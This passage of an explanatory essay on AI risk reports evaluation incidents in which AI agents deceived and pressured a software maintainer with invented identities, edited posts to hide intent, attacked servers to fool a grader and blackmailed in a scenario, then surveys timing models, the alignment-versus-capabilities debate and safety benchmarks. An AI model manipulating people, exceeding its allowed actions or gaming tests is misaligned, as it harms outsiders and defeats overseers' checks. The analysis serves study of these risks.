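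| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent events. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly questioned its contribution, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

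AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the intended limits, a situation similar to the blocked routes in *Instrumental Choices* and the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

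Unclear instructions are a better excuse in this case than in the Hugging Face attack. In its technical report, quoted in *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI accepts that nobody had told the agents to avoid manipulating people and that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI had thought such an instruction unnecessary for models with alignment training. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison is apt because a genie grants the wish but ignores what the wisher would obviously object to.

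AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its targets were real, and its evidence is mixed. At one point, models seem to have recognised that they were dealing with the real GitHub, the website that hosts the software project. Knowing that one is being tested is different from believing that the victims are fictional. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, since they were trying to fool the marker, but the servers they attacked were real.

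OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents with their own models shortly before. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show how powerful the models were. Developers do have an interest in making their products look impressive, which is a reason to give more weight to METR's review of the records and to AISI's report. AISI is a public body with no model to sell, and its report is embarrassing for it.

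### Has any system sought lasting control over people?

None of these tests and investigations found one that had. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and the one that deceived a software maintainer was trying to solve a puzzle. In Anthropic's scenario, blackmail was an attempt to control one person's decision. In each case, power over people or their property was useful for a short-term task.

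This is only weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do. These agents had limited options, and none had a realistic chance of taking control of a country. Their tasks were also short. An agent whose job was to keep a power grid running indefinitely would always have a reason to prevent interruption, and the theorem about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that, like this one, have no end date.

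The July incidents affect one part of the case Thorstad made in June, when he could still say that Palisade's agents had harmed nobody. Since then, agents have knowingly acted against outsiders to get through a test. But they were acquiring means, not resisting shutdown, and the harm was far smaller than a catastrophe. An agent that will break into a company's servers might still refuse to do something that would kill people, and METR did not investigate whether it would.

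Models may seek to survive only when a task requires it, or they may have a more general tendency to do so. Everything seen so far fits the narrower explanation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing for the general tendency by checking whether a model's decisions contradict one another. For example, a model could be shown the same facts about an old system and a better replacement, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. If it recommends the replacement only when it is the new system, a wish to finish some task would not explain the difference.

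## The argument for solving alignment first, and models of the timing

OpenAI and AISI could investigate the July incidents because the agents had no way to stop the investigations. An agent that controlled a country's computers and police might not let people investigate it, let alone correct it. The claim that alignment must come before capabilities depends on this difference.

### Why the solution would have to exist beforehand

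The argument has three steps.

1. A capable system is not automatically an aligned one, so alignment takes extra work.
2. Once a misaligned system is capable enough to take control, nobody can correct it.
3. Developers therefore have to finish the extra work before they build a system that capable.

The extra work might be small, since some improvements that make a model more useful, such as a better grasp of what people mean, also help to align it. But some work seems to remain, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised the attack as unethical and took part anyway.

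Turner argued that nobody can learn by trial and error when the risk is extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) make the same argument about *transformative AI*, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable job better than people. A misaligned system that had taken over the important decisions would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Its lead would also keep growing, because people can't copy their brains onto new hardware. It could take over without force, since companies and governments may hand over decisions to keep up with rivals that already have.

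A small chance of failure matters more when the failure can't be reversed. Suppose each new system has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. If developers can repair failures, they will have to recall about one system in every hundred. But if a single failure is final, building 50 systems carries about a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

However, failures become impossible to correct only above some level of capability, and nobody knows where that level is. If capability rises in small steps, developers will see many failures that they can still correct, as they did in July. Those lessons may not apply to a system that could win a conflict with people, because a weak agent may behave well only because it has no better options. But many weak agents have misbehaved openly, so developers have some evidence to work from.

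Growiec and Prettner add that a system has to stay aligned after launch. An AI might begin with good goals and then pursue them in circumstances its developers never foresaw, while resisting any attempt to revise them. They write the chance of catastrophe as

p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned system can't correct its goals later. If all four are 50 per cent, the total probability is about 19 per cent, and a third of that comes from systems that were initially aligned.

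### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom introduced the idea of differential development in a 2002 paper on existential risks and applied it to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The idea is that even if people can't prevent a dangerous technology indefinitely, they may be able to influence what arrives before it. For example, a deadly engineered virus would do much less harm if everyone already had the vaccine.

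The principle doesn't always favour delaying AI. In the 2014 book, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should preferably arrive before some other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people control them. The principle is also easy to abuse. Nobody can measure how much a piece of research will advance alignment or capabilities years from now, so researchers can usually persuade themselves that their own work does more good than harm.

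People often defend working on capabilities by saying that the same research produces more alignment progress than capabilities progress. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that even two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress usually isn't a good trade, because the alignment progress may be of the wrong kind.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some research is *parallel*, meaning that more people can finish it sooner by dividing it up. A thousand people who each test a different behaviour of a model can do in a month what would take one person a lifetime. Other research is *serial*, meaning that each step depends on the one before it, so adding people doesn't let anyone start the second step early.

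Suppose alignment needs three successive rounds of research, each lasting five years, and a dangerous system is 12 years away.

| Change | Years until the system exists | Years the research takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 | 3 years too late |
| Twice as many researchers | 12 | 15 | 3 years too late |
| A five-year delay to the system | 17 | 15 | 2 years to spare |
| Twice as many researchers, and each round takes a year less | 12 | 12 | Just in time |

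Now suppose the system is 16 years away, so the research would finish with a year to spare. A company does 200 person-years of parallel alignment work and 100 person-years of capabilities work, and the capabilities work brings the system two years closer. The company has kept to its two-for-one ratio, but the three rounds still take 15 years and only 14 are left.

In Soares's own example, which uses bigger numbers, alignment takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces of work that each take 25 years from start to finish. If human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for work that takes 25, even if the world gets all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange.

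Soares thinks that observing how today's models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. As evidence, he points out that Einstein needed years to develop general relativity, and that some fields advanced only when a new generation grew up with the old ideas and saw what was wrong with them. A capabilities researcher might reply that money and talent will pour into alignment once a dangerous system is close. Soares accepts that this could provide many more researcher-years, but he expects only a handful of calendar years.

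The arithmetic is right, but its conclusion depends on how much of the problem is serial, and historical analogies can't settle that. General relativity took years of work by a few people, while mapping the human genome went faster with more laboratories. The last row of the table shows that a modest gain in the speed of each round can replace a delay. AI systems might provide that gain by doing research faster than people, but researchers would then have to trust them with alignment work.

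Soares doesn't object to all research that might advance capabilities. He is more favourable to theoretical research on how minds and optimisation work, because he thinks it contributes to the serial part, though he wants researchers to be careful about publishing it.

In a 2014 essay, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked the broader question of when an hour of work to reduce existential risk is most valuable. People working later can see the danger more clearly, but early work is better for setting a field's direction, training its members and attracting new ones, and for solving problems that need many steps in sequence.

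For example, suppose a year of direct research has a 30 per cent chance of being relevant if someone does it now and a 90 per cent chance if they do it in ten years' time. Waiting triples its expected value. If the researcher spends this year recruiting two people who each do a year of research in ten years' time, the expected result is 1.8 relevant years. Ord concluded in 2014 that the next decade should go more towards building the field, and later decades more towards research on particular risks. That decade is over, so his argument now favours direct research more than it did then.

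### A solution that some developers ignore

Even if researchers solve alignment in time, the solution won't protect people from AI systems that don't use it. Companies and governments could still train AI without it because they are careless, in a hurry or doubtful that it is necessary. If ten developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of adopting the solution, the chance that all ten adopt it is about 35 per cent.

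Some alignment researchers hope to make aligned systems as cheap and capable as any others. Developers would then have little reason not to use them, since customers want products that follow instructions. But an aligned system may refuse profitable work or need slow human checks, and a developer racing its competitors might not accept that.

Another reply is that aligned systems could protect people from unaligned ones. If aligned systems start with most of the world's resources, they can copy whatever an unaligned system does to gain power, an idea known as the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Copying works well for earning money or doing research, but less well where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered viruses, or where developers have deliberately limited what the aligned systems can do.

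Partial solutions can even make things worse. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, notes that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer might launch a system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 30 per cent. It would hold back at 40 per cent, but if safety research cut the figure to 25 per cent, it would launch, and humanity would face a 25 per cent risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while.

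An alignment solution that arrives in time is still necessary, though not sufficient, so the adoption objection doesn't refute the claim that alignment has to come first.

### What faster growth would be worth

The ordering argument says nothing about the cost of waiting, and several economists have tried to include it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a society that chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction in any year. Another year is worth the risk as long as

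g > δ × v

Here g is the growth rate with AI, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the extra year, everyone becomes richer by the fraction g, but with probability δ they all die.

Suppose g is 10 per cent, δ is 1 per cent and v starts at 6. Society should run the AI, because g/δ is 10, which is greater than 6. But as people get richer, money matters less to them and life matters more, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

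How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same (logarithmic utility), society should stop after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer but the total risk of extinction has reached about 33 per cent. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) summarises Jones as finding that explosive growth outweighs the risk only if utility is nearly logarithmic or AI greatly lengthens people's lives.

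Growiec and Prettner consider a single gamble instead of a yearly one. A misaligned AI kills everyone at once, while an aligned one raises growth from 1.75 per cent a year to as much as 40 per cent. The largest risk worth taking is

1 − W₀/W₁

where W₀ is the total wellbeing of humanity without transformative AI and W₁ the total with an AI that is certain to be safe. They use a parameter θ for how fast extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, every doubling is equally welcome and wellbeing has no upper limit. Above 1 there is a ceiling, and at θ = 1.5 people have to quadruple their consumption to halve their distance from it.

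With growth of 30 per cent and wellbeing discounted at 3 per cent a year, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent if θ is 1, but only 0.28 per cent if θ is 1.5, the value they prefer. They conclude that society should avoid building transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

The very low figure depends on how much people are assumed to consume at the start. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and the published results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. This number looks like a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars, which would put the minimum at about one dollar a year. In the model, someone who consumes 47,000 times the minimum already has 99.5 per cent of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could provide, so growth can add almost nothing. The last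 column below repeats the calculation for people who consume 50 times the minimum.

| θ | Largest acceptable risk, starting at 47,000 times the minimum | Largest acceptable risk, starting at 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

A limit of 8.8 per cent is about thirty times higher than 0.28 per cent, but it is still below the 10 to 25 per cent that several heads of AI companies have estimated for the danger, according to Growiec and Prettner. The higher limit therefore still supports caution, but not the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe.

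They also ask what safety would be worth if nobody could stop AI development. Even at θ = 1, which favours taking risks, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. In a 2025 paper that Thompson cites, Jones estimates that it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the danger. The larger figure is the value of removing the risk completely, which no known spending could do, and this helps explain the gap.

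Faster technological progress might also reduce the total risk by bringing safety sooner, according to a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that Thompson describes. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous period before it can protect itself. A ten-year period with a 1 per cent risk each year has a total risk of 9.6 per cent, while a five-year period with a 1.5 per cent risk each year has a total risk of 7.3 per cent. But faster progress shortens the dangerous period only if it also speeds up the protective work, which Soares doubts.

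### What longer lives would be worth

If AI could stop people from ageing, delaying it would lead to more deaths as well as lost income. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

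His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever and live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

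The 97 per cent figure is based on average lifespans, and few people would choose on that basis. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. If someone considers 1,400 years only twice as good as 40, the largest risk worth taking falls to 50 per cent. If they consider it only 10 per cent better, the limit is 9 per cent.

The next model allows for waiting. The risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances, while people go on dying at a rate m₀ before the launch and a much lower rate m₁ after it. The best delay, in years, is

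t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. When the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for one of 50 per cent. The best delay is shorter if the risk falls very slowly or very quickly. If a 50 per cent risk falls by only 1 per cent of its value each year, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile, and if it falls by 90 per cent a year, most of the work is done after 1.7 years.

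The answers change a great deal with what people value, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

| What the model assumes about value | Best delay if a 20% risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if a 50% risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | None |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | None |
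| The same again, and extra life has diminishing value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

In the right-hand column, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the best launch time from immediately to after a wait of 29 years. If the quality of later life is also doubled, the best launch time is immediately again.

People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom argues that those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay. People in these groups may disagree. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, writes at 58 that the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, and calls the case for accelerating it abhorrent.

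### How far a year's delay must cut the risk

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today. In Bostrom's model, launching now gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years on average. If the launch waits a year, about 2.5 per cent of them die first. The delay breaks even when

0.99 + 0.975 × (1 − p) × 1,400 = 1,120

where 0.99 is the average time people live during the year of waiting and p is the risk at the end of it. The answer is p = 18 per cent, so the year has to cut the risk by about two percentage points. Research that lowers the risk by a tenth each year would only just achieve this.

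The result depends heavily on the death rate. The model uses a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year, because that rate gives people an average of 40 years left to live. But most of today's population is young and will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's population. For a short delay, the model therefore gives about three times as many deaths as would occur.

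| Risk if launched now | Cut needed if 2.5% of people die each year | Cut needed if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 80% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

The cut in risk needed to justify a delay is smaller when the risk is high, because the people who die during the delay would probably have died in the launch anyway. At a 1 per cent risk and the higher death rate, a year's delay does more harm than good even if it removes the risk entirely.

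The best delay also depends on the death rate. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of eight months if 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and 8.6 years if 1 per cent do, which is still above today's rate. So even someone who cares only about people now alive and accepts the rest of the model has a reason to wait much longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

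The required cut is smaller still for someone who mainly cares whether humanity survives. Binder weighs the risk of launching a superintelligence against other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, that a successful launch might end. Ordinary deaths don't count in this model. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe launch by a proportion equal to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

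Suppose the other risk is 0.1 per cent a year. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, a year's delay then has to cut it by only 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile, about a twenty-fifth of the figure in the first calculation. If the AI risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until it is below 1 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent of its value each year, humanity should stop waiting when the risk is still 9 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble.

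Including future generations strengthens the case for caution. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. For example, if civilisation could last a billion years at a steady level of wellbeing, one percentage point of extra safety would be worth a delay of ten million years. His two papers don't contradict each other, because only the 2003 argument includes future generations.

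### Capability first, then a pause

In his more detailed models, Bostrom questions the argument for solving alignment first. He suggests moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing before full deployment, because researchers would learn faster with the real system to study, and the system could help with their work.

In one set of his assumptions, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year before the system exists, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after it exists and 25 per cent a year for the next year. Those 1.3 years would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 10 per cent, which would take almost 13 years without the system. If the system would normally be five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to build it at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

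These speeds are guesses, and they would be impossible if the research has to be done serially, as Soares argues. Suppose the risk stays at 50 per cent until a 15-year research programme is complete, and then drops to 5 per cent. By Bostrom's method, with his high death rate, an immediate launch gives people 700 more years on average, a launch after ten years gives 554, and a launch after 15 years gives 927. Waiting the full 15 years is best, but a delay that ends too early is worse than none, because people die during the wait and the launch is no safer.

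In the model, a catastrophe can also happen only at launch, so studying a superintelligence before then is safe. The attack on Hugging Face makes this doubtful, because it took place during an evaluation. If a more capable system could escape during the pause, the argument for solving alignment first would apply to switching the system on rather than to releasing it.

The pause might not last long enough either. Bostrom notes that any developer's lead is only a few months, and a voluntary pause would end when a competitor caught up. He thinks government bans and international agreements could last longer but could backfire in many ways. Work might move to less careful developers or the military, or chips might keep improving during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which would be a disaster on his assumptions but not on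 those of Growiec and Prettner.

Testing could make a pause more useful, because developers could launch early if the results were good and wait if they were bad. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests raise the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. He assumes crude tests whose failure rate matches the risk, so a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30 per cent of the time. But a system that understood the test and aimed to be released would have a reason to pass every time.

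### When misalignment is not the same as extinction

In most of these models, people either keep control or all die, but Thompson argues that a selfish superintelligence might keep people alive and productive. If several such systems competed for human output, people could move away from the greediest. A single ruler with a long future ahead of it would take only part of what people made, because taking everything would leave less to take later. Even a system with no long-term interest in people might have to pay them for goods before they made them.

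As in the stamp example, his argument holds only while the system has no better use for people's land and energy. If he is right, misalignment is less deadly than the models assume, and waiting to prevent it saves fewer lives. Bostrom notes that even a 100 per cent chance of misalignment might be worth accepting, because a misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone.

But that figure counts years of life regardless of who is in charge. In Thompson's second case, people live under a ruler they can neither remove nor escape. Bostrom's model would count such a takeover as a success if people lived long enough, unless its user gave life without self-government a lower quality score. If people valued that life at a tenth of an ordinary one, 1,400 years of it would be worth 140 ordinary years, still more than the 40 they have now. Someone who thinks that no length of life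 could make up for the permanent loss of freedom would have to reject this way of counting altogether.

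## Whether alignment can be solved before the capabilities exist

The argument for putting alignment first assumes that researchers can solve it before anyone has built the systems it is meant for. In an online discussion, Richard Ngo confirmed that he would oppose a worldwide ban on AI experiments lasting until scholars had settled how to align a superintelligence. He compared this to asking medieval theologians to work out the correct theory of physics without doing any experiments.

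### The case that it is too early

The field's history gives Ngo's comparison some support. A researcher who had spent the years since Soares's 2015 essay perfecting ways to write a goal into a program would have solved a problem that developers no longer have, because they now train their systems instead. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, in models that didn't exist in 2015.

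Some failures also never appear in weak systems. For example, a program has to be able to tell when it is being watched to behave well only then, so researchers can't test a fix for this behavior on a program that lacks that ability. Many methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, so it may be impossible to do safety work without also advancing capabilities.

Some people conclude that capabilities research should go faster. They expect progress to be slower now than later, when computers are better and neuroscience is further along. Starting early would then give researchers more time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

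### Leaving the work until the end

Steven Byrnes replies to both the impatient and the patient version of this view in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most kinds of mental work. He uses the term *endgame safety* for the work people do just before, or even after, they start running AI powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. He accepts that some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can check the final system's code for bugs before someone writes it.

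He doesn't accept that people should therefore hurry towards the endgame. If the endgame will last two years whenever it starts, starting it in ten years gives alignment researchers 12 years to work, while starting it tomorrow gives them two.

A reader objected that hardly anyone makes the argument in that form, and Byrnes added a more sensible version, in which an early endgame might be slower because a new system would have less spare computing power to use all at once. He thinks this version depends on guessing which obstacle will be overcome last. Progress in neuroscience, for instance, might either shorten the endgame or start it. He also believes the world already has more than enough computing power for AGI and lacks only the knowledge of how to build it.

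One argument for waiting is that later researchers will understand AGI better, so money for safety should be saved for them. Byrnes agrees that they will know more, but expects them to be in a desperate hurry because someone less careful will be close behind. He shares Soares's view that much of the work has to be done in sequence, and even where more people would help, a project can't quickly hire a hundred times as many good ones. Safety findings can also influence which kind of AI developers choose to build, but only if they come early enough for a rival design to catch up.

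Researchers can see a failure without knowing how to fix it. If they catch an early system deceiving them, they might train it until they stop catching it, and end up with a system that is better at deceiving them. Or they might find that the whole design is wrong and that they have no time left to start again.

This is a convincing case against postponing the work, but it doesn't show that the work can be finished before the capabilities exist. Byrnes himself thinks some of it has to wait for the endgame. One reader who strongly agreed with him added that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, but thought the field was still very far from running out of things to do with the models it had.

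Alignment still has to be solved before people lose the ability to correct a system. Until then, researchers have plenty to experiment on, as the July incidents showed.

### Can anyone tell the two kinds of work apart?

Ngo's second objection is that the distinction between alignment and capabilities is useful to a researcher choosing a project but too loose to organise a society around. Even safety researchers disagree about which research belongs in which category, and the same people often do both. He expects that a political movement that had to prevent capabilities research whatever the consequences and promote alignment research would produce bad advocacy and corrupt institutions. If alignment researchers had to prove that their work never advanced capabilities, they would get nothing done, just as renewable energy researchers wouldn't if their experiments could emit no carbon.

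Ngo's opponent in the debate proposed letting researchers think about alignment for as long as they liked, but banning the training of models with billions of parameters until most professionals agreed on a design that was more likely to help people than to kill them. Because this rule restricts an activity, it would be much easier to enforce than one based on a researcher's purpose. It avoids Ngo's second objection but not his first, because it bans the experiments he considers necessary.

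Another participant pointed out that solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching dangerous capabilities too early might be fatal. Ngo didn't dispute this. He denied only that anyone knows which problem is harder, since experts have often misjudged a problem's difficulty a few years before a breakthrough.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to determine empirically which safety research is distinct from capabilities research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models, the strongest of them from early 2024, on 12 tests of general ability. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted sum of those scores that varied most between models. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, as each model's capabilities score.

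They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
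| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round its rules | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with capability at 0.8 was no more distinct from them than they were from each other. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a better score and call it progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

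The pattern matches Soares's distinction between understanding a value and acting on it. More capable models were better at recognising what is right, but they also flattered users more. The results in the lower half of the table give little support to the hope that alignment will simply come with capability.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the work is inseparable, though. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better brakes, but different engineers design them. Similarly, a company that spends more on training may also spend more on safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

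Later researchers have found that safety benchmarks often don't measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and reports that many of the benchmarks whose scores are independent of capability barely correlate with one another, except for three that all test jailbreaks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and often found weak agreement between benchmarks meant to test the same safety property. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned about a version of BBQ two years earlier, but BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

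Whether a model's safety score tracks its general knowledge can depend on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether the recorded actions of an AI agent were unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, while accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. On R-Judge's official metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

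Results on how models behave are also unsettled. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and a model's tendency to act safely. Wang and colleagues first found that more capable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when they tested more models.

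There is evidence that some parts of safety are distinct from capability, but there is no score that a government could use to separate safety research from capabilities research. The lack of such a score supports Ngo's view on institutions. A funder can still ask whether a particular project would matter if models got better by themselves, which is roughly what Ren and colleagues recommend.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

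*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a method of training a model on people's choices between answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, and companies came to use it in making commercial products.

It is hard to train a model on human ratings for obedience without also rewarding skill, because people prefer competent answers. When a rater picks a program that works over one that doesn't, the training rewards both. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without this kind of training beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

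Paul Christiano has defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In passages quoted in Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), he argued that RLHF made little commercial difference at the time, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that avoiding it would have created an *overhang*, meaning unused potential that someone later releases all at once, so people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change.

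Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied that obvious ideas can go unused for years when few people are looking. For a few years, only a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew how to get models to reason step by step before answering. After the technique spread, developers trained models to do it, and capabilities rose. Using up an overhang is therefore hard to distinguish from discovering a new capability. Conjecture added that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration because others would have caused it anyway, the accelerations would add up.

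Conjecture also argued that because progress is exponential, a small early push brings a lethal system much closer. This is only partly right. Suppose capability doubles every year and a new method makes every model 10 per cent more capable. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years

or about seven weeks. The gap in capability keeps growing, but the gain in time stays at seven weeks however distant the milestone is.

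A push brings milestones forward much more if it raises the rate of growth. If excitement over a new product attracted enough money to cut the doubling time from 12 months to 11, a milestone ten doublings away would arrive ten months earlier. Conjecture noted that there was little market pressure on AI research before ChatGPT, so a change in the growth rate may be the more realistic case. The main disagreement with Christiano is over how much of the pressure after ChatGPT came from RLHF and how much would have come from a chatbot trained by imitation, which nobody has measured.

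Conjecture wants overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige reward people for finding reasons to advance capabilities, and any one group can act on such a reason alone. This is a sensible precaution against self-deception. But taken literally, it would have ruled out RLHF, and researchers would have missed much of what they have since learned about how feedback shapes a model and where it goes wrong.

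### Carlsmith's safety range

Alignment could be solved in stages, before each advance in capabilities, rather than by a single deadline. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the most powerful systems a developer has built its *capability frontier*, and the most powerful systems it could build safely its *safety range*. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range at every step.

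Three things help with this. *Safety progress* extends the range. It includes better control over what an AI wants, tighter limits on what it can do and a world that is harder to attack. *Risk evaluation* shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are. *Capability restraint* means stopping when the next step would go beyond the range. In Carlsmith's analogy, someone exploring a dark cave full of toxic slime needs a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear.

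Suppose, on an invented scale, that a developer's frontier is at level 5 and its safety range extends to level 6. If research raises the range by one level a year and the frontier by two, both are at 7 after a year, which is just safe. After two years the frontier is at 9 and the range only at 8, so the developer needs either faster safety progress or a pause. Other developers have their own frontiers and ranges, so one careful company is not enough to keep AI development safe.

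This approach answers much of the objection that it is too early to work on alignment. Researchers only have to align the next, more capable system, rather than a superintelligence they have never seen, and they can study the current system while they do it. The approach fails if a new system's capabilities exceed the range where the alignment methods work and nobody notices, or if people notice but don't stop.

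It also suggests a way to speed up safety progress. An AI inside the safety range might be good enough at alignment research to extend the range for its successor. Carlsmith calls such an automated alignment researcher a *waystation*, an intermediate goal that makes the final goal easier to reach.

### What automated researchers can do so far

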